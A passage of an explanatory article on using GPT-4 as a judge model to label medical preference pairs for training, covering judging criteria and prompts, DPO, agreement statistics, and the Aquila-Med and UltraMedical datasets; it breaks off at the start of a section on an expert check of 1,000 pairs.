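# GPT-4 as a judge of medical answers: four criteria, and how reliable its verdicts are as preference data

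## Judge models, preference pairs and measures of agreement

A judge model is a language model prompted to assess answers from other models or from people. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of human voters on general questions. GPT-4 and the humans agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Medical researchers adopted the method a little later, and its use then grew very fast. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies that used a judge model, of which 7 date from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

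Developers can use a judge model's verdicts to evaluate a finished system or as training data. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Aqulia-Med LLM*, used GPT-4's verdicts to train Aquila-Med, a Chinese and English medical model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on fluency, relevance, completeness and proficiency in medicine, and the team trained the model to favour the winning answers.

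### Why developers want a judge

*CMB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 280,839 multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical examinations. Marking a model's answers to them takes no medical knowledge, since a short script can compare the chosen option with the answer key. Medical advice has no such key. A parent who asks what to do about a child's fever gets free text, and two good physicians would write different replies. The older automatic metrics are of little help because they count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and opposite instructions such as "take ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" can share many of their words.

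Physicians can judge such text, but slowly. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians and models scored summaries of patient records. A human evaluation took about ten minutes on average, while the best judge model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At the human rate, one physician would need some 1,500 hours to judge the 9,019 free-text pairs behind Aquila-Med. That figure is probably too high, since a record summary takes longer to check than two short answers, but even a third of it would be three months of full-time work for a single opinion on each pair.

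Evaluations can use less of clinicians' time without excluding them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had twenty clinicians write rubrics (criteria with points attached) for 823 clinical cases. A model could then apply those rubrics to any number of outputs. Rubrics written by a model cost roughly a thousandth as much as the clinicians' rubrics. Several of the study's authors were at the software vendor Canvas Medical.

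Zhao and colleagues treat GPT-4's verdicts as good enough to train on directly, whereas Shah and colleagues and *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of model-written second opinions, start from clinicians' judgements and check any judge model against them. The two approaches differ on four questions: whether the judge agrees with physicians, whether irrelevant features such as order or length affect its verdicts, whether the criteria measure medical quality, and how wrong labels affect the trained model.

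### Pairs, scores and reference answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers and names the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows ties. In pointwise scoring, it receives a single answer and scores it on a scale, such as 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two methods for ranking models. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, so ranking 11 models on one question takes 55 comparisons but only 11 scores. But scores can miss small differences between answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the developer replaces the judge model.

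The trade-off between pointwise and pairwise scoring is different for training data. A developer needs only two answers per question, so the number of pairs stays manageable, and the main concern is whether the judge can distinguish the two answers. If both score 4, pointwise scoring yields no preference and the developer has to discard the pair. A pairwise prompt without a tie option always yields a preference, even when neither answer is better.

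Either form can include a reference answer, which is an answer accepted as correct that the judge can compare against. The clinical part of CMB has one for each question. One case concerns a 25-year-old man who has less than a metre of small intestine left after two operations and passes watery stools more than ten times a day. The reference diagnosis is short bowel syndrome in its acute phase. A judge with this diagnosis in its prompt only has to check whether the answer matches it, instead of having to work out the correct diagnosis itself.

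Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, running each twice with the order of the answers swapped. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Instructing it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and including a reference solution in the prompt reduced it to 3. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Twenty judgements on mathematics are weak evidence about medicine, but the mechanism is not specific to mathematics, and a judge of free-text advice will often have no reference answer.

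### How training uses a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a question and two answers to it, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. When a model supplies the label instead of a person, it is usually called AI feedback. The label records only which answer the judge preferred, not how large the difference is or whether either answer is good, so two dangerous answers can form a valid pair.

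To learn from such pairs, developers need some assumption about where the labels come from. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt. It assigns every answer $y$ to a question $x$ a hidden quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

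$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9.

A developer can use preference pairs to estimate $r$ by training a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until chosen answers score above rejected ones, and the trained network is called a reward model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model.

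Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: a model that takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a normalising constant. One can solve that equation for the reward. It then equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so this awkward term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What is left contains only probabilities that the developer can compute. It helps to give the logarithm of the ratio a name, the gain of an answer:

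$$g(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss over $N$ preference pairs is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The loss is averaged over all $N$ preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The gain therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since this stage began. The loss falls as the chosen answer's gain rises relative to the rejected one's.

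At the first step the two models are identical, so every gain is zero and the model in effect assigns every pair a probability of 0.5. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. The formula treats every label as correct, so a reversed label trains the model to favour the worse answer.

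Beta controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. To bring the probability of a preference to 0.9, the difference between the two gains must reach 2.2 divided by beta. Zhao and colleagues trained Aquila-Med with a beta of 0.03, which makes the required difference about 73; a beta of 0.3 would make it about 7. A smaller beta therefore lets the same verdicts move the model much further from where it began. How far it moves also depends on other settings, and they made only two passes over the data at a low learning rate.

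### Measures of agreement

Anyone training a model on a judge's verdicts will want to know how well they match those of physicians. Several statistics measure this agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same verdicts.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

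where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater handed out verdicts at random, but at his or her own usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case of two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance alone would give 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa comes to 0.69.

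Now take pairs of medical answers in which GPT-4 wrote one answer and the other comes from an existing dataset. Suppose the judge and a physician each pick the GPT-4 answer in 90% of pairs. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they actually agree on 86% of pairs, kappa is 0.04 divided by 0.18, only about 0.22. Over a hundred pairs the verdicts look like this:

| | Physician picks GPT-4's answer | Physician picks the other answer | Total |
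|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks GPT-4's answer | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Judge picks the other answer | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge identified only three of the ten pairs in which the physician preferred the other answer to GPT-4's, although its 86% raw agreement is close to the obstetricians' 85%. A script that always chose GPT-4's answer would have higher raw agreement with the physician, at 90%, but a kappa of zero.

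*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises kappa because it can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, even if the judge handles the rare cases well, and because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. It recommends calculating the share of correct verdicts separately for each class and averaging the two. If the physician's verdicts count as the truth, the judge in the table gets 83 of 90 right in one class and 3 of 10 in the other, for a balanced accuracy of 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. The low kappa in this example is therefore not an artefact of one verdict being rare.

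Published figures show the same kind of gap between raw agreement and kappa, though the two numbers may not cover the same comparisons. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation of educator dialogues and discharge summaries with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the general question set of Zheng and colleagues, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction cannot explain that whole gap. The paper describes the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second and a tie. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from ties, since the paper's raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human labelled a tie.

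Pointwise scores require other measures, such as Pearson and Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither measures agreement. A judge that gives every answer one point more than the physician does has a correlation of 1 with the physician but never gives the same score. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example of two raters with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 whose values diverge systematically, too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other.

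A uniformly lenient judge does no harm to preference data, because the order of the two answers stays the same. Whether the correlation is between rankings of models or of single answers matters far more. Wang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4 and three medically trained annotators, but it compares rankings of 11 models. A model's rank depends on its average over many answers, and many individual errors cancel out in that average. A preference pair depends on one verdict about two answers, so the 0.93 is weak evidence about how many labels in a training set are right.

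The last measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn good answer outscores a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half. Someone must first sort the answers into good and bad. If a judge gives three good answers scores of 5, 4 and 3, and two bad ones 4 and 2, the good answer wins four of the six possible pairings, ties one and loses one, so the AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC is close to what a preference label requires, but it normally pools answers to different questions, while a preference label compares two answers to the same question. If easy questions attract both better answers and higher scores, a judge can reach a high AUC and still be poor at telling apart two answers to the same question.

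## How GPT-4 was told to compare two medical answers

Zhao and colleagues describe the judging step behind their free-text pairs in two sentences. They cite the first version of a paper on an earlier Chinese medical model, *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for the four criteria. That version does not contain the four criteria as a set, but they do appear in CMB, a Chinese benchmark that Wang and colleagues, an overlapping team in Shenzhen, published later the same year. HuatuoGPT does provide a prompt for comparing two answers directly.

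### The four criteria and their scales

Wang and colleagues wrote the criteria for CMB-Clin, the part of the benchmark with free-text answers. They collected 108 cases from official medical textbooks and removed any that depended on scans or other images, had too little information for a diagnosis, or resembled another case. Seventy-four cases with 208 questions remained. They adopted the four criteria because experts suggested them, and the paper gives no further reason. Experts also advised on the judging prompt.

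The prompt casts GPT-4 as an evaluator of other models' answers and defines five levels for each criterion. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Score | Fluency | Relevance | Completeness | Proficiency in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken, unreadable fragments | Unrelated to the question | Extremely incomplete | Plain language, no medical terminology |
| 2 | Mostly broken, little of it readable | Some relation, but mostly off topic | Almost incomplete, limited information | Some medical knowledge, little depth |
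| 3 | Moderately fluent, limited vocabulary | Relevant, but lacks focus or key details | Moderately complete, some information | Moderately complex medical information, clearly conveyed |
| 4 | Mostly coherent on complex subjects | Highly relevant, covers the main aspects | Mostly complete, most of the information | Solid grasp of terminology, minor mistakes in detail |
| 5 | Human level | Directly relevant and precisely targeted | Fully complete, all information | All medical knowledge fully correct |

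A layperson could score fluency and much of relevance. Completeness is harder because scoring it requires knowing what a full answer would contain. Proficiency mixes vocabulary with correctness, since its bottom level describes plain language and its top level describes an answer without medical errors.

Below the scales, the prompt has slots for the patient's description, any earlier conversation, the question, the reference solution and the answer under review. The scoring depends heavily on the reference solution. In the case of the man with short bowel syndrome, the second question is how to treat him, and the reference answer has four parts: intravenous feeding with fluids and electrolytes as soon as possible, drugs that slow the gut, drugs that reduce stomach acid, and small amounts of feeding through the gut once the diarrhoea is under initial control. With this list in the prompt,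 GPT-4 can score completeness largely by counting the parts an answer covers. An answer that recommends only intravenous feeding and gut-slowing drugs covers half of them. Without the list, GPT-4 would not mark an answer down for omitting a treatment that GPT-4 itself had failed to think of.

The earlier answers in the conversation are also reference answers. A model that misdiagnoses the man in the first question therefore still receives the correct diagnosis before it answers the second. Each score reflects a single answer, unaffected by earlier mistakes.

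GPT-4 has to return its four scores in a fixed machine-readable format, with no other text. A program can read this output directly, and producing it costs very little. But GPT-4 writes no reasoning before giving the scores, although such reasoning helped it in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues.

To rank models, Wang and colleagues averaged the four scores with equal weight. GPT-4's own answers received 4.95 for fluency, 4.71 for relevance, 4.35 for completeness and 4.66 for proficiency, for an average of 4.67. Fluency had little effect on the ranking of the stronger models, because eight of the nine general-purpose models scored between 4.78 and 4.99 on it, while their completeness scores ranged from 2.62 to 4.35. The three annotators whose rankings the team compared with GPT-4's used the same scales and reference solutions.

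### The comparison prompt

The CMB prompt produces a score for one answer at a time. To compare two answers directly, Zhao and colleagues turned to the work on HuatuoGPT, a model trained on a mixture of ChatGPT's text and real doctors' replies. In the first version of their HuatuoGPT paper, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model by showing GPT-4 a question with two answers from different models. GPT-4 compared the answers' advantages and then scored each answer.

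Those scores depended heavily on the other model in the comparison. Over 100 single questions, HuatuoGPT averaged 8.68 when GPT-4 scored its answers alongside those of BenTsao, a weak Chinese medical model that averaged 3.47. HuatuoGPT's average fell to 7.06 alongside GPT-4's own answers, which averaged 8.26, even though the questions were the same and HuatuoGPT's answers presumably were too. When a judge scores two answers together, then, the scores are relative and can't be read as measurements of each answer alone.

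The prompt that Zhao and colleagues print, and describe as inspired by HuatuoGPT, has no scores. It begins with the user's question and the two answers, which it labels Assistant 1 and Assistant 2. Then come the requirements:

- The assistant should use the tone, manner and vocabulary of a human doctor.
- It should keep to the point, without unnecessary elaboration, and help the conversation to progress.
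- Its description of the symptoms should be comprehensive and accurate, and its diagnosis the most reasonable inference.
- Its treatment recommendations should be effective and reliable, and should suit the severity or stage of the illness.
- Its prescriptions should take account of indications, contraindications and dosages.

GPT-4 has to compare the answers against these requirements before it gives a verdict. On the last line it writes one of three fixed sentences, which say that Assistant 1 is better than, worse than or equal to Assistant 2. Unlike the CMB prompt, this format allows some reasoning, and a program still only has to read the last line to get the verdict.

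Zhao and colleagues present this as the prompt for single-round dialogues, but its instructions are to give feedback on two multi-turn conversations, and the requirement to help the conversation progress hardly applies to a single reply. The instructions were therefore not written with this task in mind, though GPT-4 can probably cope with the mismatch.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, revised the judging prompt for HuatuoGPT's successor. They wrote a separate version for single questions and dropped the requirement that answers sound like a doctor, so that the verdict would depend on the information in the answer. This change could easily alter who wins, because HuatuoGPT's developers had trained it to speak like a doctor, and a general chatbot with equally good advice would have been rated lower for its tone. Chen and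 colleagues also had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, with the answers in both orders.

The comparison prompt and the CMB scales differ more than their shared origin suggests. The prompt omits fluency and calls for brevity, while the top level of the completeness scale calls for all the information. The prompt also names contraindications and dosages, which the CMB scales cover only under the general heading of medical knowledge. It doesn't include a reference answer, so GPT-4 has to rely on its own knowledge. Because of these differences, GPT-4 could well prefer a short, safe answer under the comparison prompt that would lose under the CMB scales.

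Zhao and colleagues used both methods in their own evaluation. GPT-4 applied the comparison prompt to 500 single questions, comparing Aquila-Med's answers with reference answers and with GPT-3.5's answers. For multi-turn consultations, GPT-4 scored each reply on scales nearly identical to CMB's, again with a reference solution in the prompt. Both evaluations tested the finished model. A separate procedure produced the training data.

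### From a question to a preference pair

The procedure starts with a medical question that already has an answer. Zhao and colleagues drew their questions from the same distribution as the data for the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. That data came from six public collections and was about 86% Chinese, with the rest in English. Some of the answers were real doctors' replies to patients, and GPT-3.5 wrote others.

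The team had already filtered the single-question material automatically. One model scored how complex each question was, another scored the quality of its answer, and the team multiplied the two scores and kept the items above a threshold. The existing answers were therefore not a random sample of medical forum posts, but a mediocre answer could still pass if its question was complex enough.

GPT-4 then answered the same question in the role of a professional and helpful doctor, and compared its answer with the existing one on the four criteria. The better answer became the chosen one in the preference pair, and the other became the rejected one. Repeating this over the dataset produced 9,019 pairs.

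GPT-4 thus judged its own answers alongside others. Apart from any self-preference (a judge's tendency to favour its own text), the criteria probably gave its answers an advantage. Zhang and colleagues describe doctors' online replies as accurate and professional but short, informal and sometimes incoherent, because doctors have little time. ChatGPT's replies are long, fluent and well organised, but general.

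In one example, ChatGPT and a doctor respond differently to a patient who writes only "I have a stomachache". ChatGPT suggests rest, a warm compress, over-the-counter medicines, and seeing a doctor if the pain persists. The doctor asks where the pain is, how bad it is and how long it has lasted, and after a few more exchanges suspects acute gastroenteritis. Taken as a single reply, the doctor's question contains almost no information. A judge that follows the completeness scale literally would have to mark it down, even though a doctor could hardly do better knowing so little.

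Zhang and colleagues had also used a model's judgements for training, but in a different way. They sampled several answers from their own fine-tuned model and had a language model such as ChatGPT rate them from 1 to 10. The rating prompt included a real doctor's reply, labelled as the standard answer, and listed accuracy, conciseness and similarity to that reply as the criteria. They then trained a reward model on the ratings.

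In Aquila-Med's recipe, GPT-4 compares the existing answer with its own on equal terms, even where a doctor wrote the existing one, rather than treating it as the reference. This is sensible because if a doctor's hurried reply is poor, a judge that rewards similarity to it will reward poor answers, whereas an open comparison lets a better answer win. The drawback is that nothing in the described procedure ties the verdict to a physician's view of the case. If GPT-4 is wrong about a drug, it can include the mistake in its own answer and then miss it when judging.

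The two methods also favor different answer lengths. HuatuoGPT's rating prompt named conciseness as a consideration, while Aquila-Med's criteria include completeness and nothing to offset it except, perhaps, relevance.

Zhao and colleagues built another 3,708 pairs without a judge, using questions with a known correct answer (mostly multiple-choice, it seems). The correct option became the chosen answer, and a random wrong option became the rejected one. Chen and colleagues print a question of this type about which of four findings is of little use for judging the prognosis of a patient with cirrhosis: ascites, albumin, blood electrolytes or prothrombin time. A pair built from it would have the correct option, "blood electrolytes", as the chosen answer and a wrong one, such as "albumin", as the rejected answer.

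These exam pairs were meant to protect what the model already knew. Training on preferences can make a model lose abilities it gained in earlier stages, a loss researchers call the alignment tax, and the team hoped that questions with fixed answers would reduce it. The exam pairs make up 29% of the 12,727 pairs, so the judge's errors can only enter through the other 71%.

DPO training made two passes over all 12,727 pairs in batches of 64, for a total of about 400 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0000002, a tenth of the peak rate in supervised fine-tuning. It rose during a warm-up and then declined along a cosine curve. With so few small updates, the model probably changed less than the low beta of 0.03 would have allowed. Training ran on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

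Zhao and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common name for preference training in general. The name could mislead here because the free-text labels came from an AI and the rest from answer keys.

### Gaps in the published recipe

The paper's most basic omission is the prompt GPT-4 received when it labelled the 9,019 pairs. The paper includes two judging prompts, both for evaluation, but neither matches its description of the labelling. The scoring prompt contains the four criteria, but it is for scoring one answer at a time and requires a reference solution. The existing answer could hardly serve as that reference, since it was one of the two answers being compared. The comparison prompt takes two answers but does not list the four criteria. Zhao and colleagues must have adapted one of these prompts or written another.

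They also don't explain how the four criteria were combined into one verdict. GPT-4 may have read both answers and named an overall winner with the criteria in mind. In that case, the model weighted the criteria itself, and may have done so differently for each pair. Or GPT-4 may have scored each answer on each criterion, and a program may have added up the scores. The weights would then be known and constant, but many pairs would end in a draw, because four scores from 1 to 5 have only 17 possible totals and competent answers tend to score near the top.

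It is also unclear what happened to ties. The comparison prompt allows "equal to" as a verdict, but the description of the training data mentions only a superior and an inferior answer. If the team discarded ties, the remaining labels are probably more reliable than if GPT-4 had to pick a winner every time, because the closest cases are gone. The number of questions before labelling would help settle this, but the paper does not give it.

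The Aquila-Med paper also omits the version of GPT-4. OpenAI has offered several models under that name, and studies from the period identify them with varying precision. Wang and colleagues write only "gpt-4", Zhang and colleagues used whichever version was online on 12 May 2023, and Chen and colleagues tested a dated version, gpt-4-0613. Without knowing the exact version, nobody can repeat Aquila-Med's labelling exactly, and a test of how well one version of GPT-4 agrees with physicians may not apply to the version that produced these pairs.

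The paper does not report how often GPT-4 preferred its own answer. If it did so in every pair, the labels would contain no information about the individual answers, and training on them would only teach the model to write like GPT-4 and unlike the existing data. A win rate of 60%, say, would show that GPT-4 was at least distinguishing between cases, whether or not it judged them correctly. Zhao and colleagues promised to release their datasets, so someone could perhaps estimate the figure by matching the answers in the pairs with those in the original public collections.

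They report no check of the labels by physicians either. Physicians could have checked a random sample of 200 of the 9,019 pairs in about 33 hours, at the human rate that Croxford and colleagues measured. If they agreed with 80% of the sampled labels, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a fairly clean dataset from a very noisy one. The earlier comparison with experts on CMB-Clin cannot replace this check, because GPT-4 had reference solutions there and scored answers one at a time.

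The most puzzling gap is the order of the answers, because the team knew that a judge can have position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In the evaluation on 500 questions, Zhao and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win or a loss only when the two verdicts agreed. They describe no such step for the training data, though they may have done it without reporting it. If they did not, and GPT-4's answer always appeared in the same position, any position bias would have pushed all the labels in the same direction. Running each comparison twice would have doubled the number of comparisons, but it would have cost little compared with writing 9,019 new answers.

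### An invented example: warfarin and ibuprofen

An invented pair of answers, with invented scores, helps show the effect of these choices. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks if they can take ibuprofen for back pain. The correct answer is to avoid it unless a doctor advises otherwise, because the combination increases the risk of serious bleeding.

The existing answer gives exactly this advice in two plain sentences. GPT-4's answer is longer and reads well. It explains how ibuprofen works, gives the usual dose and recommends gentle exercise, but it never mentions bleeding. Suppose that GPT-4, as the judge, scores the two answers on the CMB scales without a reference answer:

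| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Proficiency in medicine | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

Each score is plausible for a judge that has overlooked the drug interaction. The short answer is entirely relevant but contains few details and hardly any medical terms. The long answer loses a point for relevance because it strays a little, but otherwise seems thorough and knowledgeable. Adding the scores without weighting puts the long answer two points ahead.

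Giving proficiency more weight would not make the short answer win. If proficiency counted double, the totals would be 19 for the short answer and 22 for the long one, a wider gap than before. The short answer leads only on relevance, which would need more than three times the weight of each other criterion to reverse the result. The problem is the scores themselves, because the long answer got full marks for completeness despite the missing warning. Lowering that score from 5 to 3 would tie the answers at 16, and lowering the long answer's proficiency score as well would make the short answer win.

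A different prompt might have helped GPT-4 detect the omission. A reference answer that mentioned bleeding would have exposed it immediately. HuatuoGPT's comparison prompt might also have helped, since it includes instructions to consider contraindications and to prefer answers without unnecessary elaboration. But the instruction about contraindications only works if GPT-4 recalls this one, and in the example it had just failed to do so when writing its own answer.

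With the scores as they stand, the pair enters the training data in this form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain? |
| Chosen | Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. It relieves pain by inhibiting cyclo-oxygenase, which reduces the production of prostaglandins. The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg, taken with food. Gentle stretching and a warm compress may also help. If the pain persists, please consult your doctor. |
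| Rejected | No, not unless your doctor tells you to. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. |

The preference data doesn't include the four scores or the narrow margin between the totals, and DPO raises the probability of the answer that omits the bleeding risk relative to the one that warns of it.

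## The case for training on GPT-4's verdicts

The fullest argument for labelling preference pairs with a model comes from researchers who built much larger datasets than Aquila-Med's. They point out that experts have too little time to label training data in bulk, and that a model judges every pair by the same written standard. Their results also suggest that training can still work with some wrong labels, as long as the right ones clearly outnumber them.

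### Cost and a single standard

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a preference label cost $0.67 from a human annotator and $0.06 from a model. The gap has since widened. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now puts a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a model's label at less than a cent. Human labour costs about the same from year to year, while models become cheaper and better at the task.

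A physician would need roughly 1,500 hours to label Aquila-Med's free-text pairs, which would cost around $150,000 at $100 an hour. A model would cost less than $100 at Lambert's price. Most academic groups could not afford the physician, so their alternative to a model's labels is usually no preference training at all.

People often disagree about which answer is better, so one argument for using GPT-4 is consistency. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 score 255,864 answers to about 64,000 general instructions and took several steps to keep its standard fixed. They split quality into four aspects (following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) and described each score from 1 to 5 in writing. GPT-4 had to give a reason for every score. It also received all four answers to an instruction in the same prompt, so that it would judge them equally strictly.

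Three students then compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, compared with 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students slightly more often, on about 60%, and with their majority vote on 69%. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preference better than any one person's. If they are right, a single GPT-4 label is more useful than a label from one of these students.

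In the same study, however, GPT-4's verdicts diverged from the students' on coding, mathematics and logic questions. When another expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts and not GPT-4's. Medical questions often depend on facts too, and a consistent standard is of little use for those questions if the judge gets the facts wrong.

### Are mostly correct labels enough?

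Large-scale training on a model's preferences began in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. A model chose the better of two answers using a principle from a written list. Anthropic's researchers combined the model's choices with human labels, so their results did not show whether a model's labels could replace human ones.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested that. They trained one version of a small model on human labels and another on labels from a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large. People preferred the AI-feedback version's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback version's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two versions directly, they had no significant preference. On a harmlessness test, 88% of the AI-feedback version's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of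 the human-feedback version's.

With the best prompts, the PaLM 2 labels behind these results agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs but only 69% of helpfulness pairs. The two trained models still performed about equally well. Some of the disagreements were surely human errors, but this is still good evidence that a model can learn what people like from labels that are often wrong.

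Suppose that 25 pairs can each teach a model that an answer about a drug should mention its dangerous interactions, and that the judge has a 70% chance of labeling each pair correctly. If its errors are independent, most of the labels are correct in 98% of such groups. At 60% accuracy, most are still correct in 85% of groups.

The case for training on these verdicts depends on the errors being independent. A judge that misses the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen will mislabel every pair where the correct label depends on it, and adding more such pairs only repeats the error.

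Accuracy also mattered in Lee and colleagues' own experiments. Of two models that differed only in how closely their training labels matched human preferences, the one with the closer match won significantly more often. And people without medical training could not have noticed many of the errors that matter in a medical answer. The paper's impact statement recommends extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where it says carefully trained human experts should be the gold standard.

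AI feedback has since become a default method for training language models. Lambert advises newcomers to try it first but expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. He also reports that companies still see human data as a major technical advantage. Since late 2024, developers have also had judge models score answers against a separate rubric for each question, and have trained models directly on those scores.

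### UltraMedical, the fullest medical example

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *UltraMedical*, applied AI feedback to medicine on a far larger scale than the Aquila-Med team. Three of them had also worked on UltraFeedback, and the design is similar:

1. The team collected about 410,000 medical instructions. Roughly half were exam questions, a fifth concerned research abstracts, and the rest were open-ended. GPT-3.5 rated their difficulty, and the highest-rated ones from each source, about 100,000 in all, went on to preference labelling.
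2. Eight models answered each of these instructions. They were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, five open models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Mixtral families, and a medical model that the team had trained itself.
3. GPT-4 received all eight answers in one prompt, with a reference answer where one existed. It gave each answer written feedback and a score from 1 to 5, then ranked all eight.
4. The team converted the scores and ranks into preference pairs.

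Each instruction yielded one DPO pair, with the highest-ranked of the eight answers as the chosen response and a random lower-ranked answer as the rejected one. Drawing the rejected answer at random probably makes the labels more reliable than always using the runner-up, because the best answer usually beats a random lower one by a wider margin.

The reward model needed more data, so the team used every pair of answers with different scores. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so 100,000 instructions give at most 2.8 million pairs. About 1.8 million remained after ties were excluded. GPT-4 gave equal scores in roughly a third of all possible pairs, which is a lot of data to lose by scoring answers on a scale with only five levels.

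If several answers tied for first, the team chose GPT-4's. The other top answers could not be used as the rejected answer, so no DPO pair taught the model to prefer GPT-4's answer to an equally good one. But the rule meant that GPT-4's answers were chosen more often than they would have been on scores alone, and a model trained on them can pick up GPT-4's style along with the medical content.

The prompt also rewarded how an answer was written. A score of 5 required impeccable writing as well as scientific accuracy and in-depth knowledge. An answer had to clearly come from an AI assistant to match the description of a 4, while one that resembled a health blog matched the description of a 3. GPT-4 was to break ties by considering clarity, richness of information and natural language, none of which concerns medical correctness.

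As a precaution against self-preference, the team judged the answers with a newer version of GPT-4 than the one that wrote them, although the two versions are closely related. The many exam questions had reference answers, which were a stronger safeguard.

The whole dataset and its test set cost roughly $20,000, mostly in fees for GPT-4 Turbo, so scoring each of the 800,000 answers cost at most about two and a half cents. A physician spending one minute on each answer would have needed more than 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The strongest practical argument for a judge model is that nobody would have built a dataset of this size with physicians.

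### What experts made of 1,000 pairs

Unlike the Aquila-Med team, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report a human check. They set aside 1,000 pairs for a test set and recruited three experts, each with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine, to choose the better answer. They kept a pair if at least two experts agreed on the label. That left 777 pairs:

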